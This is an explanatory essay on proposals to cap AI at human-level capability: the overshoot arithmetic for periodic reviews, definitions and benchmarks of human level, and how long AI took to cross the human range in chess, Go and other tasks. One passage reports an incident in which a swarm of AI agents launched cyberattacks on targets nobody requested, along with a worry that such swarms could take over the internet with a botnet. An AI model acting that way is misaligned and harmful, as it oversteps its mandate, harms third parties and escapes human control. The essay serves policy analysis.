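# Capping AI capability at human level, and how fast progress passes it

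## What a human-level cap is and why the pace of progress matters to it

A human-level cap is a rule or technique for keeping AI systems from becoming much more capable than people. It could be a law against training any model with more than a set amount of computation, or an agreement among companies to stop at a certain test score. It could also be a training method that leaves a model about as capable as the people whose work it learned from. A rule has to limit something measurable, because an inspector can't measure whether a model is "no smarter than a person".

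Proposals for caps concern general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Few people want to forbid narrow systems such as chess programs, though these have played better than any human for many years. In *Keep the Future Human*, one of the fuller cases for a cap, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments put hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI, while industry continues to build strong but controllable tools.

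Human level means performing as well as a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks, with stated time and tools. The human range on a task is the span from a beginner to the best living person. In chess, it runs from someone who has just learned the moves to the strongest grandmaster. A system is superhuman at a task when it does better than the best living person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so a system can be superhuman at many tasks without being superintelligent.

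A cap on how capable AI becomes is also different from a speed limit, which only restrains how fast capability rises. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asks for limits on speed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A cap and a speed limit can be combined. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, moved closer to the idea of a cap on 30 November 2026, when it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

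### Can it, should it, and how fast

Arguments about caps tend to run three questions together.

Whether anyone can hold AI near human level depends partly on two engineering questions: whether a model that learns from human work levels off near human ability, and whether outsiders can verify what a company has trained. It also depends on politics, because a cap that binds one company or country but none of its rivals may limit very little.

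In deciding whether to cap AI at human level, people weigh the benefits they expect to lose against the dangers they fear. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a cap might delay or prevent some of those cures. Aguirre thinks people could not meaningfully control a system far more capable than they are, even if it cured diseases.

Whether AI will move quickly from human level to far beyond it is a forecasting question, which a person can answer without preferring any particular outcome.

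How fast AI will progress, whether a cap is desirable and whether one is possible are separate questions. Someone may expect very fast progress and still oppose a cap because they expect superintelligence to be safe or rivals to cheat. Someone else may think a cap is desirable but impossible. But the pace of progress affects the other two questions. If AI gradually passes human ability over decades, people can see what goes wrong with the first slightly superhuman systems before deciding whether to impose a cap. If it does so within months, they have to decide beforehand, with much less evidence. Fast progress increases both risks of the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which policymakers may entrench useless measures by acting too early or leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive data.

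Suppose that a regulator examines the most capable model once a year and wants to halt development at the top of the human range, and that capability rises at a steady rate.

If AI takes 20 years to cross the range, it covers 5% of the range between one yearly review and the next, so the regulator can review it about 20 times along the way. Even if a model passes the cap the day after a review, AI will exceed the cap by only 5% of the range by the next one.

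If AI takes six months to go from beginner level to surpassing the best living expert, a yearly review has only about a 50% chance of falling within that period. Otherwise, the regulator finds a model worse than a beginner one year and a model better than any living expert the next, with no review in between at which it could have acted.

Delay in acting counts in the same way as delay in looking. The most by which a model can overshoot the line is

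overshoot = speed × (time between reviews + time needed to act on a review).

If a government needs a further year to turn a finding into a binding stop, the overshoot rises from 5% of the range to 10% in the slow case, and from two ranges to four in the fast case. To limit the overshoot to 5% in the fast case, the regulator would have to review about every nine days and act at once. Setting the line lower as a safety margin would not make yearly reviews workable in the fast case, because the margin would have to be two ranges. That would put the line well below beginner level, and the cap would forbid systems that hardly anyone thinks dangerous.

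Faster progress makes a cap both more important and harder to run. Yearly reviews work when progress is slow, but then people could probably manage without deciding on a cap in advance. When progress is fast, they need to decide early, and yearly reviews are close to useless. This is also the best argument for combining a cap with a speed limit, because stretching the passage through human level from six months to several years would make yearly reviews useful again.

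The calculation is crude because it treats capability as one number that rises evenly, whereas progress comes in steps with new models and differs from task to task. The pace could also quicken if AI takes over AI research (an "intelligence explosion"). Some writers hold that the human range is a narrow part of the range of possible ability, in which case AI would normally cross it quickly. However, some caps don't depend on detecting a model while it is within the human range. A developer has to plan the computation for a large training run before starting it, so an inspector can check the plan and refuse it.

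The present may be nearer to the faster of the two cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. Amodei was responding to an incident in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's worry, not a measurement, and it concerns one dangerous ability rather than the whole human range. But if it is even roughly right, a yearly review is already too slow for that ability.

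### How developers make a model

Proposals for caps attach to particular stages in the making of a model, so it helps to know the stages.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. Large models have billions or trillions of weights. To train the network, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve a numerical score. In pretraining, the first stage, the score reflects how well the model predicts the next piece of a text, using a large fraction of everything good that people have written. The model's average error in these predictions is its pretraining loss.

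A toy example from Bhatia (2026), *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, helps explain how predicting the next word can produce something like skill. In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia invented a language for the puzzle with 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop. Each sentence starts with 16 symbols describing the scrambled board, followed by one symbol per move, and ends with the full stop when the puzzle is solved. A network that predicts the next symbol after the board description is in effect choosing the next move. If it does this reliably on boards that were not in its training data, it can solve the puzzle.

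Ordinary pretraining works the same way on human language, which is far messier. Human text contains proofs, programs, diagnoses and legal arguments, and a model that predicts them well has to learn some of the skill that went into them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many other methods in use as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

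Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. Developers set the model tasks and reward good results, instead of rewarding it for matching human text. The things models learn at this stage include solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless assistants, according to Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The change of reward may matter a good deal for a cap, because a solution that no person would have thought of now earns as much as a familiar one, provided it works.

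The last step is to put the model to use. Developers can use it just to answer questions, or they can turn it into an agent, which takes actions itself. To do this, they give the model tools, such as web search or the ability to run programs, and software that feeds each result back to it as new input, so that it can carry on with a long task alone. They can also have several copies check one another's work, or let the model reason at length before it answers. All of this takes computation at the time of use, sometimes a lot. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model, probably used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each question of a puzzle test called ARC-AGI, which a competent person can answer in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. Because the same weights can perform at quite different levels depending on the tools and the amount of computation, a cap on "a model" has to specify both.

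Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In March 2025, Aguirre put it at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ for models like the GPT series, Claude and Gemini. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds nonstop, they would need around a billion years to do that many. More training compute reliably improves a model on clearly defined measures, which is why people who want a cap so often base it on compute. However, with better data and methods, a model can reach the same ability with fewer operations.

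A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare models with one another and sometimes with humans. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of doctorate-level science questions. By Aguirre's figures, human experts average 70% on it and o3 scored 88%. This doesn't settle whether o3 was superhuman in the strict sense, because the best expert may have scored well above the average.

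### A line that AI has already partly crossed

A human-level cap is harder to set because AI's capabilities are uneven and, as of December 2026, some already exceed human level. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent progress and cites a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove this hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, so if AI has now proved it, AI did better on that task than the best living person. AI is clearly ahead on some simpler tasks. Aguirre noted in 2025 that AI systems far exceed people at rapid arithmetic and at memory tasks.

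The same researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built their benchmark from 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models get 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When a model has to be right every time, over repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, those five average 85.8%, and the best scores 92.4%.

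Kelly and colleagues picked questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so the scores show that gaps exist but don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involve seeing rather than reasoning. The five best models get every group of related questions right when one success in four tries is enough, which suggests that they can do the tasks, but not yet reliably, whereas most adults can count mugs correctly every time. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence".

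A rule against any superhuman ability would outlaw the leading models now in use and, read strictly, even pocket calculators. A rule that applied only once AI had overtaken people at everything might not restrict models that were far better than people at cyberattacks or AI research, because they still lagged at some other task. A cap adopted now has to limit systems that already exceed human ability at some tasks but not others, so its effect depends heavily on which tasks its drafters count.

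Anyone who wants to set or judge such a limit first has to define human level by choosing which people to compare AI with, on which tasks, and with what time and tools. The next step is to forecast how fast AI will pass that level. The forecast depends on how long AI took to cross the human range on tasks where it has already done so, how much room those tasks leave above the best humans, and whether progress speeds up once AI does the research. The next questions are whether training on human work would keep a system near human level without any rule, and whether stopping there is wise. Only someone who thinks it is wise needs to choose what to limit, with training compute and pretraining loss as the leading candidates, then find a way to test whether a given model is below the limit, and finally make the limit hold across companies and countries.

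## Saying what human level means before setting a limit

When OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "I do think we're there." AGI usually means AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

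A cap on AI at human level needs a precise definition of "human level", because a company that could lose a product over the cap will contest every undefined word. A usable definition has to specify which people the AI is compared with, on which tasks, with how much time, with which tools and at what cost.

### One test, several verdicts

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games without instructions, so players have to discover by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, had 458 members of the public play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. The results show how much each choice in a definition of human level can matter.

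Whether an AI has reached human level depends partly on which people it is compared with. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the test as 100% solvable by humans because at least two players beat each game. But on the 25 public games, players finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Astra scored 62.7% on a harder set of 55 games under standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That is worse than a panel of about ten people, at least two of whom will finish any given game, but probably better than one ordinary person. The comparison is rough because Astra's score also depends on how few moves it needed.

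ARC Prize scores an AI on each level by dividing the number of moves a human needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. An AI that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 gets 1%. The human used for comparison was originally the second-best player on that level, and is now the median player among only those who completed it. Nobody has tried to find the best living player, so these scores can't show that a model is superhuman at the games.

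The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, changed Astra's result even more. Astra got 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes it wrote down, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median finisher on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The second harness is arguably the fairer comparison, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, although someone could object that it gives the model extra help.

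A third setup is harder to defend as equal because Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and route planners for particular games, while the human players didn't even have a scratch pad. This kind of help can also work on one game and not another. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test's technical report, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores 0% on one game unaided and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had developed on a few of the public games. On another game, it scores 0% with or without the harness.

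People had 90 minutes for about nine games, or about ten minutes each. Time doesn't count toward the score, so a model that spent an hour on each game could beat them on moves despite being much slower. The amount of reasoning also affects the score. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on its low reasoning setting and 62.7% on its highest.

A definition of human level could also require AI to match people at the same price. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. If people finish 42% of attempts, a finished game costs about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's price. (ARC Prize puts the human cost at 0.067 cents an attempt, counting only the electricity that would power a player's brain.) By a same-price definition, Astra is below human level at these games. But Genewein,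 Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If Astra's price fell at that rate, it would drop below $35 in about 20 months, with no change in what the model can do.

The AGI Society also lists results that OpenAI reported for Astra on other kinds of task, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks done by typing commands to a computer. These percentages don't compare the model with people, and very few people could answer the mathematics questions. Still, a drafter who judges human level by mathematics and one who judges it by computer work could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

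### What published definitions measure

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed "Levels of AGI", an early scale for comparing AI with human performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises its upper levels. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The scale rates narrow systems separately, so the Go program AlphaGo was a narrow Virtuoso, while the general systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging", the level below Competent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who thought the split between narrow and general too coarse and proposed five degrees of generality.

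A regulator could set a limit at one of the ladder's existing levels. However, a model could match skilled adults on "most tasks" and still be very bad at others. "Skilled adults" is also a more demanding comparison than it may sound, because the median skilled translator, for example, is far better at translation than the median adult.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used a different person as the standard, a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed at simple tasks. A model that does everything on the list scores 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics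 and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

Those scores are now old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 figures. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, in an essay with Laura Hiscott, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025).

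Newer scores would be of only limited help to a regulator because the scale stops at human level. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics, and a later model that proves theorems no mathematician could prove would also get 10%. A regulator could use the score to tell that a model has reached human level in some ability, but not how far the model has exceeded it.

A newer Google DeepMind framework avoids some of these problems. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also divide cognition into ten faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people each system outperforms in each faculty. So far they have illustrated the method only with hypothetical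 systems, and they think existing tests leave large gaps, for example in attention and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the top score in the sample, because it is hard to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum. The same problem makes it hard to set a cap at the top of the human range. The best performer among 1,000 randomly chosen adults is roughly one in a thousand, while the best living mathematician is one in billions. A regulator who wants to set the cap at that level has to recruit top performers for each task, and can't be sure of having found the best ones.

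These frameworks also treat weaknesses in ways that suit their own purposes better than a regulator's. A model might outperform 95% of skilled adults at everything except memory, yet be unable to retain anything new. "Levels of AGI" could rate it Expert. Hendrycks and colleagues would score it at about 90%, short of AGI, and compare its condition to amnesia. Burnell and colleagues would say it has a significant cognitive weakness. A ban on AGI as either of these two groups defines it would permit this model, however strong its other abilities. Looking at an AI's weakest abilities is the right way to judge whether it has fully matched people, but a cap has to depend on its strongest abilities, or at least its dangerous ones.

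Aguirre comes closer to this by reading AGI as a combination of autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). He sees the danger in systems that have a high degree of all three. A chess program is intelligent but narrow. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and may be highly intelligent, but it has little autonomy. Both could be among the controllable tools that Aguirre would still allow. His "full AGI" must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top expert level, which no single human can do.

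The test addresses the worry behind a cap better than a percentile does. Its weak point is that autonomy is easy to add later. Aguirre himself thought it 90% likely that human-level agency would come from combining existing models with techniques already known in 2025, such as software wrappers that turn a model into an agent. So a model can count as a tool when its developer sells it and stop counting as one when a customer connects it to other software. The test has to apply to the whole working system, and someone has to repeat it when the system changes.

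### Speed and numbers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

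Most published definitions of human level concern how well a system performs. Burnell and colleagues want to measure response speed, but separately from the ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed for a tenth of the score, and a model that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets no more credit than one that reads at human speed. None of these measures includes the number of copies running. A cap based on them would let a developer run a permitted model as fast, and in as many copies, as its computers allow.

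Suppose that a cap holds a model to the quality of one good expert, and its developer runs 10,000 copies at 10 times human speed. Then

work in one year = 10,000 copies × 10 = 100,000 expert-years.

This is conservative in that it leaves out the extra hours a copy can work. A human expert works perhaps 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so if each copy does ten times as much per hour and never stops, the total is more than four times higher.

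The numbers in the example are plausible. Aguirre imagines superintelligence as, at a minimum, many AGIs that are each far more capable than the top human expert and run at 100 times human speed. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends, 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient methods, and round the product down to tenfold growth a year in what the world's AI hardware can do. Over five years, that growth would multiply capacity by 100,000, which is also the ratio between the whole workforce in the example and one copy at human speed. This assumes that the trends continue and that all the extra capacity goes into running the model, though some would surely go into training or larger models.

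The calculation also assumes that the work divides perfectly. Most projects contain steps that have to wait for other steps. If *s* is the share of a job that can't be divided, the time the copies need, as a fraction of the time one human expert would need, is

*s*/10 + (1 − *s*)/100,000.

If *s* is zero, the copies finish 100,000 times faster than the expert. If it is 1%, they finish about 990 times faster, and if it is 10%, about 100 times faster. The work that can't be divided would also limit a team of 10,000 human experts, so by the formula the copies always finish ten times faster than that team. Extra copies help only with the work that can be divided. Speed helps with all the thinking, but neither one shortens a six-month drug trial.

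How AI workers are organised also matters. Ten thousand copies of one expert share that expert's blind spots and may all have the same bad idea. But they can communicate at machine speed and pass on whatever one of them learns. Aguirre lists both advantages, and no human workforce has them.

Running many copies of a model can make up for each copy's lack of skill where a computer can check the answers, as with formal proofs and much software. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 copies solves it is above 99.99%. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so the true figure is lower, but a test that gives one copy one attempt would still badly underestimate what the group can do.

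How much this matters again depends on what the AI is compared with. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and one of their four routes to it is large groups of cooperating AI agents. By that standard, a developer could build a superintelligence entirely from models that each stay within an expert-level cap. To prevent this, the cap would also have to limit the total work the copies do, for instance by limiting the computation used to run them. Aguirre proposes restricting that computation as well as the computation used for training.

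### Does intelligence have a scale?

Some critics think human-level intelligence can't be clearly defined. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts but can't do algebra, and there is no obvious way to weigh one ability against the other.

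A related objection is that test scores can put models in order but don't show how far apart they are. Going from 40% to 50% on a test may take much less improvement in ability than going from 85% to 95%, or much more. Indices that combine many tests into one number have the same problem, because their units depend on statistical assumptions. Without a real unit, it is hard to say how fast AI is approaching a limit or how far past it a model has gone.

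Aguirre concedes that people differ too much for there to be one human level, and that AI would surely be far above human level in some abilities and well below it in others. He keeps the labels anyway because they mark thresholds in AI's effect on society.

A cap can work without a true scale of intelligence. Drink-driving laws limit blood alcohol, which is an imperfect proxy for being unfit to drive because people differ in how well they tolerate alcohol. The limit is useful because impairment generally rises with blood alcohol and the police can measure it. A cap on AI needs a measurable quantity that generally rises with capability, at least for models near the line. There is some reason to think one exists. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that a variety of AI abilities are highly correlated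 with pretraining compute.

But AI developers choose what their models learn, whereas drivers can't train themselves to pass a breath test while drunk. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts an argument by François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, that enough training data can make a model skilled at a task without giving it any general ability to reason. A developer could therefore build a model that is excellent at cyberattacks but mediocre at nearly everything else, and it would fall well below a limit on average ability. This is a good reason to set separate limits for the few abilities that people fear most, whatever general measure a cap uses.

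## How long AI took to pass through the human range, task by task

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that people badly overestimate how far apart human minds are. A village idiot and Einstein look like the ends of the scale of intelligence because they are the dullest person anyone meets and the cleverest anyone can name. Yudkowsky drew a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left and the line continuing to the right. He called the distance between the two people "tiny, in the space of brain designs".

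Bostrom based a forecast on this picture. In a talk excerpted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, he imagines it taking many years of hard work for AI to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", a leading physicist.

### Is the gap between people small?

Yudkowsky's main reason is that people share one brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps differ by a few minor genetic tweaks. A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. Yudkowsky calls the everyday scale of intelligence parochial, because people deal socially only with other people, and thinks a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. If small adjustments separate a dull brain from a brilliant one, engineers who have built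 a dull AI may need only small adjustments to make it brilliant.

That last step is the weak one, because forecasting requires an estimate of how long developers will take to get from one level of ability to the next, and brain anatomy doesn't provide it. The choice of scale can also reverse the conclusion. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses an openly made-up scale with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200. An AI that climbed this scale at a steady speed would take 2.8 times as long to get from the village idiot to Einstein (140 points) as from a rat to the village idiot (50 points).

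*The range of human intelligence*, from Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, gives a fuller reply. It argues that on many tasks, the best people are many times better than mediocre ones. A 1957 study of scientists found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Nearly all of these scientists and students were probably above average.

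The reply also questions what people's shared brain design proves. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations also arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not brains were easy to improve. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. An engineer may therefore find it hard to get from a slightly damaged brain to an undamaged one, even if that step is small for nature.

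This argument also limits what Grace's side can claim. If people would vary a lot in any case, that variation is poor evidence that AI will progress either quickly or slowly, and AI's own record is better evidence.

### Dating the crossing

AI Impacts studied one task at a time, so it mostly avoided having to rank whole minds on one scale, an idea that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* examines. For each task, the group's researchers chose levels of human performance, such as beginner, expert and champion, and looked up when the best AI first passed each one. The crossing time is the time between AI passing the lowest level and passing the highest.

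Chess has the best data. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace set beginner level at a rating of 800 and the top of the human range at 2,882, the highest rating any person had reached. A 1957 program apparently played at about 800, though Grace couldn't trace the source of that figure. In 2006, 49 years later, a program called Rybka was rated 2,902. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is the stronger player overall.

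For Go, the start date is less certain than the end date. Early programs rarely entered human tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. For draughts, the end date is doubtful. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), Arthur Samuel had a program that probably played at beginner level or better by 1956, and a program called Chinook officially beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994. But Tinsley withdrew with cancer after the first six games were drawn, so the match showed only that Chinook was close to the best player's level.

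There is no date at which AI clearly passed the best human players of the video game StarCraft. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, thinks that from the game's release in 1998, programmers could have written a bot that beat beginners. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had placed about 13th on that year's circuit. In October 2019, Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* reported that AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of players, so some people were still better than it.

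ImageNet is a test in which a person or program has five guesses to name what is in a photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the untrained human mark at 19% error, the median for five people drawn from Korzekwa, his colleagues and a few friends. The trained mark is 5.1%, the error of one person who had practised the categories. AlexNet, a neural network, reached 15.3% in 2012, and another network reached 4.5% in 2015. Crossing the range therefore took three years, whereas reaching the untrained mark had taken researchers at least 14, which makes this the one case that looks like Bostrom's forecast. The exact figure depends on the marks. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* starts at twice the trained person's error, ends at half of it, and gets four years.

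Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs. Tests for it are scored on sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they correctly clear. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, puts the average eye specialist at 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first automated system, in 1996, scored 88.4% and 83.5%. Google's system of late 2016 scored 97.5% and 93.4%, about as good as the eight specialists it was compared with. Johnson calls this about ten years of progress, but the two systems are 20 years apart, and in that time AI moved only the short distance from just below expert level to expert level.

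A system that beats experts on a test set may still be unable to replace them in a clinic. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later trial in Thailand in which a system matched retina specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of the photographs as too poor to read.

The table adds limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. The game has no beginner mark because developers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs.

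| Task | Starting mark | Finishing mark | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | New player, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | 20 |
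| Limit poker | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | One trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Only the ranges for chess, draughts and Go run from beginner to roughly the best living player, and all three are board games. Even so, decades are much longer than "a few moments", and a regulator doing yearly reviews would have had plenty of warning in every case except ImageNet.

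The cases are weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's original claim, which concerned brains. A chess beginner usually hasn't practised, and may well have an excellent brain. Much of the gap between beginner and champion therefore comes from training, while the village idiot and Einstein are supposed to differ in something more general. *The range of human intelligence* similarly notes that general intelligence may behave differently because training matters less to it. I.Q.-like differences among equally practised players might cover a much smaller part of the chess scale, but none of these studies measured that.

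### How a range becomes a number of years

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives two fair measures of how long AI took to cross the human range in Go. Programs took about 20 years to go from losing to children, even with a large handicap in the program's favor, to beating a world champion. They took six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating that champion. Chess ratings help explain why the two figures differ so much.

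The Elo system rates players so that the difference between two ratings predicts their results. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

Equal players expect 0.5 each. A player who is 400 points ahead expects 10/11, or about 0.91.

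A beginner is rated about 800, and Kasparov was rated about 2,850 when Rybka passed him, so the range between them is 2,050 points. The crossing time is the range divided by the speed:

- at 50 points a year, 2,050 / 50 = 41 years;
- at 400 points a year, 2,050 / 400 ≈ 5 years.

Each year's program would score about 57% against the previous year's at the slower speed and about 91% at the faster speed. Real chess programs gained 2,102 points in 49 years, or about 43 a year.

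Most people start paying attention to AI late. If professional level in chess is an Elo rating of 2,200, a program that reaches it is only 650 points below Kasparov. Closing that gap takes 13 years at the slower rate of progress and about 20 months at the faster one. Someone who first noticed AI at professional level would see it pass the best humans quickly, even if its progress through the whole human range had taken decades.

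Speed can also change a great deal within one task. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows a yearly list of engines for small computers, on which the leader was rated 1,631 in 1984 and had passed the best humans by 2005. That is nearly 60 points a year. Go sped up far more. In October 2017, DeepMind revealed a version of AlphaGo that won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. By the Elo formula, the gap between them is

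400 × log₁₀(0.89/0.11) ≈ 363 points.

Over five months, that is about 870 points a year, more than twice the faster speed above. Games between two versions of one program may exaggerate how much stronger the new one is against people. But after programmers had worked on the task for over 30 years, progress at the end was clearly fast enough to cross a 2,050-point range in two or three years. An AI that starts now might therefore cross even a wide human range quickly.

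### Length of task as a measure for general-purpose models

General-purpose models have no Elo rating for work. The closest equivalent is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%.

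METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. (The average is a geometric mean, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate.) It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. This has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the task in place of the opponent.

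A 12-hour horizon refers to the time human professionals need for a task, not the time a model spends on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's professionals come to each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model could do 12 hours of an experienced employee's job.

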